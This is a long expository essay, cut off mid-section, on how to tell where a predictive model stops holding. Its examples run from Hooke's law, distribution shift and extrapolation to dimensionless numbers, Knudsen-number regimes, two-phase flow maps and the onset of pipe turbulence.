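# Regime Maps and Domains of Applicability: How to Tell When a Predictive Model Stops Holding

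## What it means for a model to stop holding

A predictive model is a rule, equation or computer program that people use to work out what some part of the world will do. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines a model more broadly, as a representation of part of the world in a form that people can readily manipulate. Any such representation leaves things out. The omissions do harm only when someone applies the model to a case where they matter, and engineers, chemists, statisticians and ecologists put a good deal of work into finding where those cases begin.

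The same problem arises for AI systems such as language models. Developers use test results to predict how these systems will behave in use, but the situations with the gravest consequences may be too dangerous to stage as tests. Older sciences have used theory, experiment, distance from data, benchmarks and historical tests to find the limits of their models. The following sections discuss these kinds of evidence one at a time, and then what they offer for AI.

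### A spring that obeys Hooke's law until it yields

Hanging twice the weight on a spring stretches it twice as far. This is Hooke's law, F = kx, where F is the force, x the stretch and k the stiffness of the spring. Suppose a spring stretches two centimetres for each newton of load (a newton is about the weight of a 100-gram bar of chocolate), and tests from 0 to 5 newtons in one-newton steps have all matched the law as closely as a ruler can show. Up to the yield point, which for this spring is 8 newtons, the metal deforms elastically, so the spring returns to its old length when the load is removed. Beyond that point, some of the stretch becomes permanent and each further newton stretches the spring by more than two centimetres.

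Comparing the law with the measurements is validation. The National Research Council defines validation as assessing whether the quantity of interest falls within some tolerance of the prediction, where the tolerance depends on the model's intended use. A one-millimetre error matters in a laboratory balance but hardly at all in a luggage scale. William Oberkampf, a consultant on engineering simulation, uses the word more strictly in *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), a discussion from NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers. In his sense, validation assesses accuracy without judging it good or bad, and it strictly applies only at the points where measurements were taken. A prediction for 2.5 newtons is an interpolation because it lies between tested loads, while a prediction for 6 newtons is an extrapolation. Interpolation is usually safer, but Oberkampf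 warns against assuming that accuracy stays constant even there, because a model's approximations hold better under some conditions than others.

A regime is a range of conditions in which the same mechanisms dominate, so that one model can serve throughout. The spring has an elastic regime below 8 newtons and a plastic one above. A model's domain of applicability is the set of cases for which theory or tests support its stated accuracy. Chemists call this the *applicability domain*, which the glossary of their international union, IUPAC, ties to the properties or structures for which people consider a model's predictions reliable. Someone who has only the six measurements can defend a domain of 0 to 5 newtons, while someone who also knows the metal's yield strength can defend one that runs nearly to 8 for the same spring. Because the domain depends on this supporting knowledge, the National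 Research Council rejected bare claims that a model is "validated" and said that such a statement has to name the quantity, the accuracy and the domain.

Defining a model's domain takes judgement even in simple cases. In the Council's example, experimenters test a model of falling balls by dropping a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 metres, then want a prediction for a softball dropped from 100 metres. A cautious user would trust the model only for the three tested balls at the tested heights. A more liberal user would trust it for any ball whose radius and density fall within the range of those three, including the softball. But the softball's surface may be smoother or rougher than theirs, which would affect its air resistance.

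### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether a model still holds for a new case may be asking whether the case is unlike those in the tests, whether a different mechanism governs it, or how large the error will be. As the spring example shows, a yes to the first question doesn't settle the other two, though people often assume it does.

| Load on the spring | Unlike the tested cases? | Different mechanism? | Error of Hooke's law |
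|---|---|---|---|
| 3 newtons | No | No | Negligible |
| 6 newtons | Yes | No | Negligible |
| 8.1 newtons | Yes | Yes, yielding has just begun | Very small |
| 10 newtons | Yes | Yes | 3 cm |
| 3 newtons, after an earlier overload | Not by its load | No, the spring is elastic again | 3 cm |

In the last row, the spring is permanently three centimetres longer because someone once hung a load of 10 newtons on it. A load of 3 newtons, from the middle of the tested range, now brings its end nine centimetres below the original resting position, whereas the law predicts six.

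Materials science has many cases like the 6-newton load, which are new but well predicted. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the formation energy of crystals (the energy gained or lost when a compound forms from its elements), each time withholding every material that contained one chosen element. They designed the tests to be out-of-distribution, meaning that the test cases came from a different distribution than the training data. Yet one neural network scored an R² above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, for 85% of the withheld elements, and a much simpler model built from decision trees did so for 68%. Most of the withheld materials lay in regions that the training data covered well, because these models describe an element by attributes such as its electronegativity and its place in the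 periodic table. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were exceptions. Their chemistry relates to formation energy in a drastically different way, and on the hardest tasks more training data improved the predictions little or made them worse. Whether a case is novel therefore depends on which variables describe it, and the absence of an element from the training data was a poor guide to novelty.

### Changes in the cases and changes in the relation

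Statisticians distinguish two ways in which new data can differ from old. In covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), the mix of cases changes but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The pictures look different, but the same animals still count as cats. Increasing the load on a sound spring from 5 newtons to 6 is also a covariate shift. In a change in the relation, which much of the literature calls concept shift, the same inputs produce a different outcome, as with the overloaded spring. In symbols, with x for the inputs and y for the outcome, covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs, while a change in the relation alters p(y|x).

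Such a change often comes from an unrecorded variable, which for the spring is its history of loads. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) traces changes in the relation in tabular data (rows of records, such as census returns) to missing variables and hidden confounders. In image recognition, where people label pictures consistently, covariate shift is more common. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared 172 pairs of old and new data from eight tabular datasets and found that changes in the relation were the most frequent kind of shift. Eight datasets is a small sample, but the result suggests that the field, which has mostly studied covariate shift, has paid too little attention to changes in the relation.

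It also makes monitoring harder. Someone who watched only the loads on the damaged spring would see no change, and *Explanation Shift* (2023) argues more generally that tracking a model's inputs and predictions is not enough. Monitoring can also raise false alarms, because many shifts leave a given model's performance unchanged and some improve it, according to *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022).

With some outcomes from the new setting in hand, an analyst can work out how much each kind of change contributed to a drop in accuracy. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, took a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It learned from West Virginia, where it was right 70% of the time, and in Maryland it was right 61% of the time. Write E(a, b) for the average error over the people in group a when the relation in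 state b holds, and "shared" for the kinds of people common in both states. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

- E(shared, West Virginia) − E(West Virginia, West Virginia)
- E(shared, Maryland) − E(shared, West Virginia)
- E(Maryland, Maryland) − E(shared, Maryland)

The first is large if Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model already did badly in West Virginia. The second isolates the effect of similar people having a different chance of being employed in Maryland. The third comes from kinds of people who are rare or absent in West Virginia.

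The second difference includes only shared cases, because nobody has observed the relation in West Virginia for kinds of people who don't live there. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) prove that the usual measure of a changed relation becomes arbitrary once new cases fall outside the old data. They propose comparing each new case mainly with nearby old ones, which gives a definite answer. Their bound on the error assumes that the model's output doesn't change abruptly between nearby cases. The method also requires recorded outcomes from the new cases, so it can't be used to learn in advance how the relation behaves where no data has been collected.

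### Combinations that nobody sampled

A case has combination novelty when the value of each variable is familiar but the combination is new. Suppose ecologists have measured plant growth at hot, dry sites and at cold, wet sites, and want to predict growth at a hot, wet site. Its temperature and rainfall are each within the sampled range, but no sampled site was both hot and wet.

Two rules can agree at every sampled site and still differ widely elsewhere. Suppose warmth and water are each scored from 0 to 10, the sampled sites are either hot and dry (warmth 10, water 2) or cold and wet (warmth 2, water 10), and plants grow by 2 units at all of them. Growth might equal the smaller of the two scores, because plants can grow only as fast as the scarcer resource allows, or it might equal one sixth of their sum. Both rules give exactly 2 at every sampled site, but at a hot, wet site with scores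 of 10 and 10, the first gives 10 and the second about 3.3.

Checking each variable against its own range would miss the problem. A stricter check uses the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. *Everything all at once* (2025) treats the hull as the border between interpolation and extrapolation. The hot, wet site falls outside because the band runs straight from one cluster to the other. A mild site with moderate rain falls inside, although no similar site has been sampled either. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) warns of such empty areas within the hull, especially when there are many variables or they are correlated. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a point just outside the hull but close to known cases may be easier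 to predict than one in a sparse region inside it.

### Why a good fit cannot settle what lies beyond the data

Return to the six measurements of the spring. Hooke's law fits them with x = 2F, in centimetres and newtons. So does this equation:

x = 2F + 0.00002 · F(F − 1)(F − 2)(F − 3)(F − 4)(F − 5)

The added term is zero at every tested load and stays below a hundredth of a millimetre between them. At 10 newtons the two equations give 20 and 23 centimetres. More tests below 5 newtons might rule out the equation with the added term, but anyone can write another whose added term is zero at the new loads too.

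King and Zeng (2006) proved in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that the farther an inference lies from the data, the more it depends on the analyst's choice of model, even among models that fit the data well. For the falling balls, the National Research Council's report describes one version of the model that includes the physics of air resistance, and another that ignores the air and adds a correction fitted to the tested balls. The second also fits the known drops well, but the Council trusts it less for higher drops because the correction has no physical derivation.

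Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that any statistical guarantee outside the range of the data needs a further assumption, because there is no information there. Flexible machine-learning models assume almost nothing about the process behind the data, so they do very well between data points, but their output can be arbitrary beyond them. AI weather models, for instance, have predicted record-breaking events less accurately than physical models have. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events, offers the mild assumption that the tails of most well-known distributions, far enough out, take one of a small family of shapes. Moderately large floods therefore carry information about larger ones. The theory would help little with the spring, because measurements below 5 newtons show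 no sign of its yielding. The National Research Council singles out this danger, that a process unimportant in the tests may be important in the case being predicted.

Knowledge of the mechanism can justify extrapolation. In *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014) divide a physical model into highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of momentum, and the less reliable empirical rules embedded in it. They allow the whole model to go beyond the tests provided each embedded rule stays within its tested range. For example, a load of 40 newtons hung from ten identical springs side by side is eight times any load in the tests. The prediction of eight centimetres is still sound, because the balance of forces holds and each spring carries only 4 newtons, which is within the tested range.

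## Dimensionless numbers and regime maps derived from theory

When physicists know the equations that govern a system, they can often work out where a simplified version will fail before testing it. Simplifying means dropping an effect, such as friction or the fact that a gas consists of separate molecules, and the full equations give the size of the dropped effect relative to those that remain. The comparison usually gives a dimensionless number, a combination of quantities whose units cancel. Fluid mechanics has dozens of these numbers, and engineers use them as the axes of regime maps, charts whose boundaries mark where one regime gives way to another.

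### How units reduce the number of variables

A physical law cannot depend on whether people measure in metres or feet. The American physicist Edgar Buckingham built on this in 1914 with what is now called the Buckingham pi theorem. If a problem has n variables whose units involve k fundamental dimensions, such as mass, length and time, then any law connecting the variables reduces to a relation among n − k independent dimensionless combinations, known as pi groups. More exactly, k is the rank of the matrix that lists the units, which is lower than the number of dimensions when, for example, two dimensions occur only in a fixed combination. A. Vaschy had published the theorem in 1892 and D. Riabouchinsky in 1911, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem in Dimensional Analysis*.

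An engineer wants to know how much pressure a fluid loses per metre of pipe. She assumes that this loss, G, depends on the fluid's average speed, density and viscosity (its resistance to shearing), and on the pipe's diameter.

| Quantity | Symbol | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure loss per metre | G | mass · length⁻² · time⁻² |
| Average speed | U | length · time⁻¹ |
| Diameter | D | length |
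| Density | ρ | mass · length⁻³ |
| Viscosity | μ | mass · length⁻¹ · time⁻¹ |

Five variables and three dimensions leave two pi groups. To find one of them, look for powers a, b and c that make ρᵃUᵇDᶜ/μ dimensionless:

- Mass cancels if a − 1 = 0, so a = 1.
- Time cancels if −b + 1 = 0, so b = 1.
- Length cancels if −3a + b + c + 1 = 0, so c = 1.

The result, ρUD/μ, is the Reynolds number, which engineers usually write as Re = UD/ν, where ν = μ/ρ is the kinematic viscosity. Applying the same procedure to G gives the friction factor, f = 2DG/(ρU²), where the 2 is a convention. The unknown law must therefore have the form f = φ(Re), with a single input. Testing every combination of ten values each of speed, diameter, density and viscosity would take 10,000 runs, whereas testing ten values of Re takes ten.

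Units alone do not settle which groups to use, since Re² or f · Re would serve equally well in the theorem. *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues, 2022) describes another way to find groups when the governing equation is known, by comparing the sizes of its terms. For most liquids and gases, the governing equations are the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid. In a flow of speed U and width D, the inertia term is typically of size U²/D and the viscous friction term of size νU/D². Dividing the first by the second gives UD/ν again. The Reynolds number therefore measures how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity, which the derivation from units could not show.

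### Small tests that stand for large systems

If the friction factor f depends only on Re, then two pipes with the same Re have the same f, whatever their size and whatever fluid they carry. This is an example of dynamic similarity. Two flows are dynamically similar if their boundaries have the same shape and the forces at corresponding points are in the same ratio throughout.

Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly (2011), in *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science*, describe friction measurements in two pipes of very different sizes. At Princeton, Mark Zagarola and Alexander Smits used a "superpipe" 34 metres long and 12 centimetres wide, filled with air at up to 187 atmospheres. A group at the University of Oregon ran several gases and liquid helium through a tube 28 centimetres long and about half a centimetre wide. The first apparatus weighs about 25 tons and the second about an ounce.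 Where the Reynolds numbers of the two experiments overlap, the friction factors agree to within about 2%.

Matching the Reynolds number can be hard. An attack submarine 110 metres long, moving at 10 metres per second, has a Reynolds number of about 1.1 billion. A 6-metre scale model in the same water would need to move about 18 times as fast to match it. Towed at a realistic 10 knots, the scale model reaches only about 30 million, too low to reproduce the submarine's turbulence. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center reached about 1 billion by testing scale models in a wind tunnel filled with cold, dense gas, which has a lower kinematic viscosity.

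But in a wind tunnel, the speed of sound also matters. It is much lower in air than in water, so a fast stream of air may compress in ways that water around a submarine does not. Engineers commonly ignore compression when the Mach number, the flow speed divided by the speed of sound, is below about one half. Bolster and his co-authors point out that complete similarity would require every dimensionless number to match, which in practice happens only when the two systems are identical. The experimenter therefore has to judge which mismatches are harmless.

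That judgement can go wrong even when theory supplies sensible candidates. In a spinning container of fluid heated from below, the rising of warm fluid competes with the effects of rotation. Experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that rotation lost control when two thin layers near the container's walls, one set by rotation and the other by heat, became equally thick. One would have expected the change when the Rossby number, the ratio of the two forces, was near 1. That number and the ratio of the layers' thicknesses are both dimensionless and have a physical rationale, but only the thickness ratio marked the boundary.

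### A friction law carried too far

Water at room temperature has a kinematic viscosity of about one millionth of a square metre per second. If it flows at 0.1 metres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide, then

Re = (0.1 × 0.02) / 0.000001 = 2,000.

At this speed the water can move in smooth parallel layers, called laminar flow. Solving the Navier–Stokes equations for laminar flow gives f = 64/Re exactly, so f = 0.032 and the water loses 8 pascals of pressure per metre of pipe.

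If the water speeds up to 0.5 metres per second, Re rises to 10,000, and flow in an ordinary pipe is turbulent. For turbulent flow in smooth pipes, engineers use a correlation that Heinrich Blasius fitted to measurements, f = 0.316/Re^0.25. It gives f of about 0.032, or a pressure drop of roughly 200 pascals per metre. The laminar law gives f = 64/10,000 = 0.0064, or 40 pascals per metre. This is too low by a factor of five, so a pump chosen using the laminar law would be far too weak.

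Smooth parallel layers remain a valid solution of the Navier–Stokes equations at Re = 10,000, but the assumption that the fluid will move that way fails, and nothing in the formula 64/Re indicates this. The Reynolds number is the axis of validity in this example, the variable along which the law goes from holding to failing, but the derivation above does not give the value at which this happens. Experimenters found by measurement that friction jumps near Re = 2,000.

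For some flows, the position of the next regime boundary remained uncertain despite careful measurement. In a layer of fluid heated from below, the heat flow rises as a power of the Rayleigh number, a dimensionless measure of the temperature difference. A group in Oregon found a power of 0.31 across eleven orders of magnitude. A group in Grenoble with nearly identical apparatus found that the power rose to 0.39 above a Rayleigh number of about 2 × 10¹¹, perhaps because a new regime had begun. Bolster and his co-authors reported in 2011 that later data favoured the Oregon result but that the experiments still disagreed at the highest Rayleigh numbers. The two powers predict similar heat flows in the laboratory, but the predictions differ about tenfold when extended to a Rayleigh number of 10²⁴, which is within the range of natural flows in planets and stars.

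### The Knudsen number and the limits of the fluid equations

The Navier–Stokes equations approximate a gas as a continuous substance, although it consists of molecules that fly freely between collisions. The average distance between collisions is the mean free path, λ, and dividing it by the size of the system, L, gives the Knudsen number, Kn = λ/L. In air at sea level, λ is about 0.07 micrometres, so Kn is a few millionths for a 2-centimetre pipe and about 0.07 for a one-micrometre channel in a microscopic machine.

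Kamal, Chinnappan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel radial basis function surrogates for noise-robust DSMC-CFD coupling*, set out the conventional regimes:

| Knudsen number | Regime | What engineers solve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Continuum | Navier–Stokes, with the gas at rest against the walls |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | Slip | Navier–Stokes, with the gas sliding along the walls |
| 0.1 to 10 | Transition | The Boltzmann equation, usually by simulating particles |
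| Above 10 | Free molecular | The Boltzmann equation, with few collisions between molecules |

The Boltzmann equation describes how many molecules are at each place with each velocity, and it holds in all four regimes. This makes the Knudsen number an unusually clear test of a model, because physicists can derive the approximate equations from the more general one and see what they lose. Xiao, Schotthöfer and Frank (2022), in *Predicting continuum breakdown with deep neural networks*, summarise the derivation, which writes the distribution of molecular velocities as a series:

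distribution = equilibrium + Kn · (first correction) + Kn² · (second correction) + …

Keeping the first two terms of the Chapman–Enskog expansion yields the Navier–Stokes equations. The omitted terms shrink rapidly if the Knudsen number (Kn) is small, but otherwise they matter. Hooke's law, by comparison, does not indicate when a spring will yield.

#### A safe average and an unsafe corner

A single Knudsen number for a whole flow can hide trouble in one part of it. The remedy is a local version, the gradient-length Knudsen number:

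Kn_local = λ · |∇Q| / Q

Here Q is the density, temperature or speed of the gas, and |∇Q| is how steeply it changes with distance. A value of 0.05 means that Q changes by 5% over one mean free path. Engineers customarily stop trusting the Navier–Stokes equations wherever the value is higher than this.

In *Kinetic study of Reaction-Control-Jet Interference in Rarefied Hypersonic Crossflow*, Theofilis and Grabe (2026) give an example from spacecraft steering. They simulated a 1975 wind-tunnel experiment in which a helium jet blew out of a flat plate into air moving at 11 to 12 times the speed of sound. In the densest air tested, the global Knudsen number, based on nozzle width, was 0.021. With the jet off, the local Knudsen number stayed below 0.05 almost everywhere. With the jet on, the local number near the nozzle exceeded 0.05 by a factor of 10 to 100. The global number was the same in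 both runs because it depends only on the oncoming air and the nozzle width.

Their study also contains an error that you could not detect from the Knudsen number, because both simulations involved tracked particles and so were valid for rarefied gas. To save computing time, they tried replacing the round jet with an endless slot, which reduces the problem to two dimensions. The two-dimensional simulation was adequate for the thickness of the gas layer along the plate, which came within 4% of the three-dimensional value. But it overestimated the peak pressure caused by the jet about twelvefold, probably because air can flow around a round jet but only over a slot.

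#### Where the threshold lies

Published thresholds differ. Xiao and colleagues list two criteria based on gradients that use 0.05, one based on stress and heat flow that uses 0.1, and one based on the statistics of molecular velocities that uses 0.25. The criteria measure different things, so their thresholds need not agree, but no one has proved that any of them works for every flow. A fluid simulation alone can't show whether a threshold works, because it tracks only averages such as density and temperature, not the molecular velocities that would reveal the error.

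Xiao, Schotthöfer and Frank trained a neural network on cases where the full distribution was available, labelling each case by how far the Navier–Stokes version departed from it. They present this as a criterion without tunable parameters, but the labels depend on a chosen tolerance for that departure.

The global limits vary too. Kamal and colleagues end the continuum regime at a Knudsen number of 0.001, while other engineers end it at 0.01. Xiao, Xu and Cai (2018), in *A velocity-space adaptive unified gas kinetic scheme for continuum and rarefied flows*, attribute this partly to the lack of a universal rule for choosing the length L. The choice can change which regime a gas falls in. Peravali, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *An improved numerical simulation methodology for nanoparticle injection through aerodynamic lens systems*, studied devices that shoot particles through a thin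 gas into the path of an X-ray laser. At one setting, the gas had a Knudsen number of 0.024 relative to the device, so it flowed through as a fluid, but 524 relative to the 69-nanometre particles it carried, so it struck them as separate molecules.

#### Switching models in the middle of a flow

Particle simulation works in every regime, but in dense gas it takes too much computation to be practical. The standard method, direct simulation Monte Carlo, moves computational particles that each represent many molecules and chooses their collisions at random. It needs cells smaller than the mean free path and at least 15 to 20 particles in each. Theofilis and Grabe's three-dimensional run used about 3 billion particles and took 23 hours on 7,680 processors. Denser gas has a shorter mean free path, so it requires more cells and more particles.

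Hybrid codes use each method where it is needed. The one that Peravali and colleagues built works as follows:

1. It solves the Navier–Stokes equations throughout the device.
2. At each point it takes the largest of the global Knudsen number and the local numbers for density, temperature and speed.
3. Wherever that value exceeds 0.05, it hands the region over to particle simulation.
4. At the border, it uses the fluid solution to work out how many molecules enter the particle region and how fast they move.
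5. It joins the two solutions into one picture of the flow.

Here the program itself uses a domain of applicability. One weakness is that step 2 relies on a Navier–Stokes solution that may already be wrong in the regions it is meant to identify. Even with the right description of the gas, the team's standard formulas for the drag on a nanoparticle gave too large a force in slow, thin gas compared with experiments, and the team had to correct them separately.

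### Flow-pattern maps for gas and liquid in a pipe

Oil pipelines often carry gas and liquid together. The liquid may lie along the bottom with gas above it (stratified flow), fill the pipe in intermittent plugs (slug flow), or coat the wall around a core of gas (annular flow). Pressure loss and heat transfer depend strongly on the pattern, so engineers want to predict it. They use maps made by two methods, and comparing the methods shows what theory adds.

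Empirical maps are drawn from observations. Baker's 1954 map combined the flow rates of gas and liquid with properties such as density and surface tension. In 1974, Mandhane and colleagues plotted the superficial velocity (the speed each fluid would have if it filled the pipe alone) of the gas against that of the liquid. Their axes have units, so dynamic similarity cannot be used to apply the boundaries to other systems. According to *Universal gas liquid flow pattern map* (2023), Mandhane's boundaries apply to air and water at atmospheric pressure in pipes 1.27 to 5.1 centimetres wide, and a different pressure or diameter needs new ones. Many oil pipelines are far wider and run at much higher pressure.

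Taitel and Dukler (1976), in *A model for predicting flow regime transitions*, derived their regime boundaries from physical mechanisms without using any observed transitions. They considered a wave on the liquid in a stratified flow. Gas speeds up as it passes over the crest, which lowers the pressure there and pulls the wave upwards. If this suction is stronger than gravity, the wave grows. When there is plenty of liquid, the wave blocks the pipe and forms a slug. When there is little, the gas sweeps the liquid around the wall into an annular film. Because each step is a balance of forces, an engineer can redo the calculation for another fluid or pipe. Barnea later extended the approach to pipes at every angle, according to the engineering encyclopedia Thermopedia.

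Maps derived from theory still contain some doubtful numbers. Taitel and Dukler took "plenty of liquid" to mean that the pipe was at least half full, and Barnea and colleagues later lowered this to 35% to allow for gas trapped in the slugs. The mechanism behind a transition can also change with pipe width. Experiments in the 1980s showed that growing waves usually produce annular flow in narrow pipes, but that in wide ones the main cause is droplets torn from the surface and thrown against the wall. A map based on wave growth can therefore be wrong for a wide pipe even if its calculations are correct. Unlike with an empirical map, an engineer can then identify which assumption failed.

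Machine learning offers a more flexible way to draw empirical regime maps. *A Predictive Model for Steady-State Multiphase Pipe Flow* (2019) describes a map produced by a program that combines many decision trees, trained on flow patterns from one researcher's experiments. The map's boundaries nearly match the researcher's own, except where there are no data points. All such maps depend on how observers label the flow, and *Deep Learning as a Tool to Predict Flow Patterns in Two-Phase Flow* (2017) points out that observers disagree even on how many flow patterns exist, especially near the transitions. Some of the apparent error near a boundary is therefore disagreement about what to call the flow.

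### Finding which effects dominate

Dominant balance is a wider method based on comparing the sizes of terms, as in the derivation of the Reynolds number. In a dominant-balance regime, a few terms of the governing equation nearly cancel one another and the rest are small enough to ignore. But the same terms may not be small everywhere.

In 1752 Jean le Rond d'Alembert calculated that a steady flow exerts no drag on a sphere, although real flows do. *Objective discovery of dominant dynamical processes with intelligible machine learning* (Kaiser, Saenz and colleagues, 2021) traces this paradox to neglecting friction throughout the fluid. Ludwig Prandtl resolved it in 1904 by showing that friction always matters in a thin boundary layer next to the surface. For a body of length L in a fluid of speed U and kinematic viscosity ν, the layer's thickness δ can be estimated by equating viscous friction,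 of size νU/δ², with inertia, of size U²/L. This gives δ of about L/√Re, where Re = UL/ν is the Reynolds number. For a one-metre plate at Re = 1,000,000, the layer is about a millimetre thick. A large Reynolds number therefore justifies ignoring viscosity in nearly all of the fluid, but not in the boundary layer, which determines the drag.

Working out such balances by hand takes skill, and it works best when one effect is overwhelmingly larger than another. Callaham, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Learning dominant physical processes with data-driven balance models*, automated it. They treat each term of the governing equation as a coordinate in what they call equation space. A simple case is Burgers' equation, which describes how a wave steepens into a shock:

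u_t + u·u_x − ν·u_xx = 0

The three terms in Burgers' equation represent the change in speed over time, the wave's transport of itself, and viscosity. Evaluating them at one place and time gives three numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in equation space. Away from the shock, the viscous term is close to zero, so the points from that region lie near a plane. A clustering algorithm groups points that vary in the same directions, and a second algorithm identifies the directions in which each group varies appreciably. These directions are the group's active terms, and groups with the same active terms form one regime. In the resulting regimes, viscosity is active only in a narrow strip along the shock.

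In simulated flow over a flat plate, the method recovered the regimes of boundary-layer theory without being given them. One of the layers it found thickened as distance to the power 0.81, close to the 0.8 that theory predicts. But it dropped some terms that matter. In a simulation of light pulses in an optical fibre, it never selected the term for the glass's delayed response, which physicists consider critical to how the pulse first breaks up. In a simulated nerve cell, it left out three electrical currents that were smaller than the others but important to the cell's behaviour. A term can be small at every moment and still change what happens later, so its size is an imperfect guide to the error from omitting it.

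The boundary between regimes is also partly a choice, since terms often change smoothly from place to place. Kaiser and colleagues propose a score for each possible division, which is high when the retained terms are similar in size and much larger than the discarded ones. If no division scores better than keeping every term, their method keeps them all. Measurement noise was also a problem, because calculating the terms means taking differences between nearby values, which magnifies small errors. In *Weak Dominant Balance for Robust Identification of Dynamically Consistent Fluid Flow Structure*, Ahnert, Lagemann and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier method deteriorated with as little as 1% noise. Their version averages the data against smooth functions and differentiates those functions instead of the data. It found nearly the same regimes in a simulation of flow along a wavy channel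 as in laboratory measurements of that flow.

### Ranking variables by the information they carry

Suppose the equation is unknown but measurements are plentiful. Yuan and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Dimensionless learning based on information*, search the many pi groups that Buckingham's theorem allows for the ones that reveal most about the outcome. They rely on a theorem that limits the accuracy of every possible model using a given set of inputs:

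error ≥ c · e^(−I)

Here *I* is the information that the inputs share with the outcome, and *c* depends on how variable the outcome is and on how error is measured. If the inputs carry no information about the outcome, *I* = 0 and no model can beat guessing. If *I* = 2.3, the bound falls to a tenth of its value at *I* = 0. An exact law requires *I* to be infinite.

They tested the method on data generated from the Colebrook equation, a standard formula for friction in turbulent flow through smooth or rough pipes. It recovered the correct two groups, the Reynolds number (in inverted form) and the roughness height divided by the pipe's diameter. The unavoidable error was 40% as large as the error from guessing with roughness alone, 20% with the Reynolds number alone, and almost zero with both. The method also found the regimes by calculating how much of the available information each group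 supplied in different parts of the data. Roughness alone determined the friction in one region and both groups mattered in the other, which matches the classical division between fully rough and transitionally rough flow.

For heat transfer in supersonic flow over rough surfaces, the usual count gives seven pi groups, so testing every combination of three values of each would take 3⁷ = 2,187 experiments. Yuan and Lozano-Durán found that two well-chosen groups left an error of only 8%, and using just those two would cut the number of experiments to nine. The bound also shows when a better model is worth looking for. On this problem, a small neural network with 9 adjustable parameters achieved 30% of the best possible accuracy and one with 781 achieved 98%, so a larger network could improve very little with the same inputs.

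The bound applies to any model, but only for new cases drawn from the same distribution as the data used to calculate the information. If every pipe in the sample had been in the fully rough regime, the method would have ranked the Reynolds number as nearly worthless, and a model that left it out would have made wrong predictions for smoother pipes. The ranking also depends on which kind of error matters, since the variables that best predict ordinary cases may not be the best for extremes. With many variables, estimating the information takes so much data that the result may be inconclusive.

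### Variables missing from the list

Every method in this section requires prior knowledge. Buckingham's theorem and the information-based search need a list of the relevant variables, while the Knudsen number and the clustering in equation space need the governing equations. In MIT's instructions for applying Buckingham's theorem, students first think about which variables are important, and the later algebra does not replace that step.

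Checking units sometimes reveals that a variable is missing. Bolster and his co-authors consider how far a star bends a passing ray of light. An angle is dimensionless, but the star's mass and the ray's distance from it can't be combined into a dimensionless number. Adding the gravitational constant and the speed of light completes the list. In the pipe example above, checking units would not have revealed that the engineer had left out the roughness of the wall, because her units cancelled without it. Suppose two pipes both have a Re of 1,000,000, but one is smooth and the other has bumps a hundredth of its diameter high. The Colebrook equation gives friction factors of about 0.012 and 0.038. On a map with Re as its only axis, the two pipes occupy the same point, although the rough one has about three times the friction.

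Measurements can reveal an omission of this kind. If the terms in equation space do not add up to zero, the equation lacks a term or contains a wrong one. In the information-based method, an error that persists even with all the listed variables included may come from a variable that nobody recorded, or from too little data. Both checks need measurements from conditions in which the missing effect is active, so data from smooth pipes alone would not reveal that roughness had been left out.

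## Pipe-flow experiments on the onset of turbulence

In 1883 Osborne Reynolds identified the number that governs flow in a straight pipe and estimated that turbulence sets in near Re = 2,000. Nobody could fully justify a critical value until 2011, as Barkley (2016) recounts in *Theoretical perspective on the route to turbulence in a pipe*. The delay is surprising because pipe flow is nearly ideal for modelling, with known equations and a single governing number. But whether a flow turns turbulent also depends on how strongly it is disturbed, and near the critical value a patch of turbulence can travel hundreds of kilometres before it dies out or spreads.

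### An onset that moves with the apparatus

Reynolds released a thread of dye into water flowing through a tube. The dye formed a straight line while the flow was laminar and broke up into swirls when it became turbulent. The flow became turbulent at an Re of about 2,000 if the water was disturbed as it entered, but Reynolds delayed the transition to about 13,000 by calming the water at the inlet. In 1961 W. Pfenniger kept a flow laminar up to an Re of 100,000. According to *Transition to Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (Avila, Barkley and Hof, 2023), even two identical set-ups can become turbulent at considerably different values of Re if they stand at different latitudes, where the Earth's rotation distorts the flow differently, or if the water in one is slightly warmer than the room.

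The laminar friction law is still accurate at Re = 10,000 if disturbances in the pipe are small enough for the flow to stay laminar, but it fails badly at that Reynolds number in an ordinary pipe. An engineer therefore can't predict where the law will fail from the Reynolds number alone. Reynolds suspected that laminar flow was stable against small disturbances and unstable against larger ones.

### Why tiny disturbances die out and larger ones may not

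For decades theorists looked for a value of Re at which laminar flow becomes unstable to the slightest disturbance. They substituted the laminar solution plus a disturbance u into the Navier–Stokes equations. Most of the resulting terms are proportional to u, but one is proportional to its square. If u is a thousandth of the flow speed, the squared term is about a millionth, so they dropped it. The solutions of the remaining linear equation are combinations of modes, patterns that keep their shape while they grow or shrink exponentially. A flow is linearly stable if every mode shrinks.

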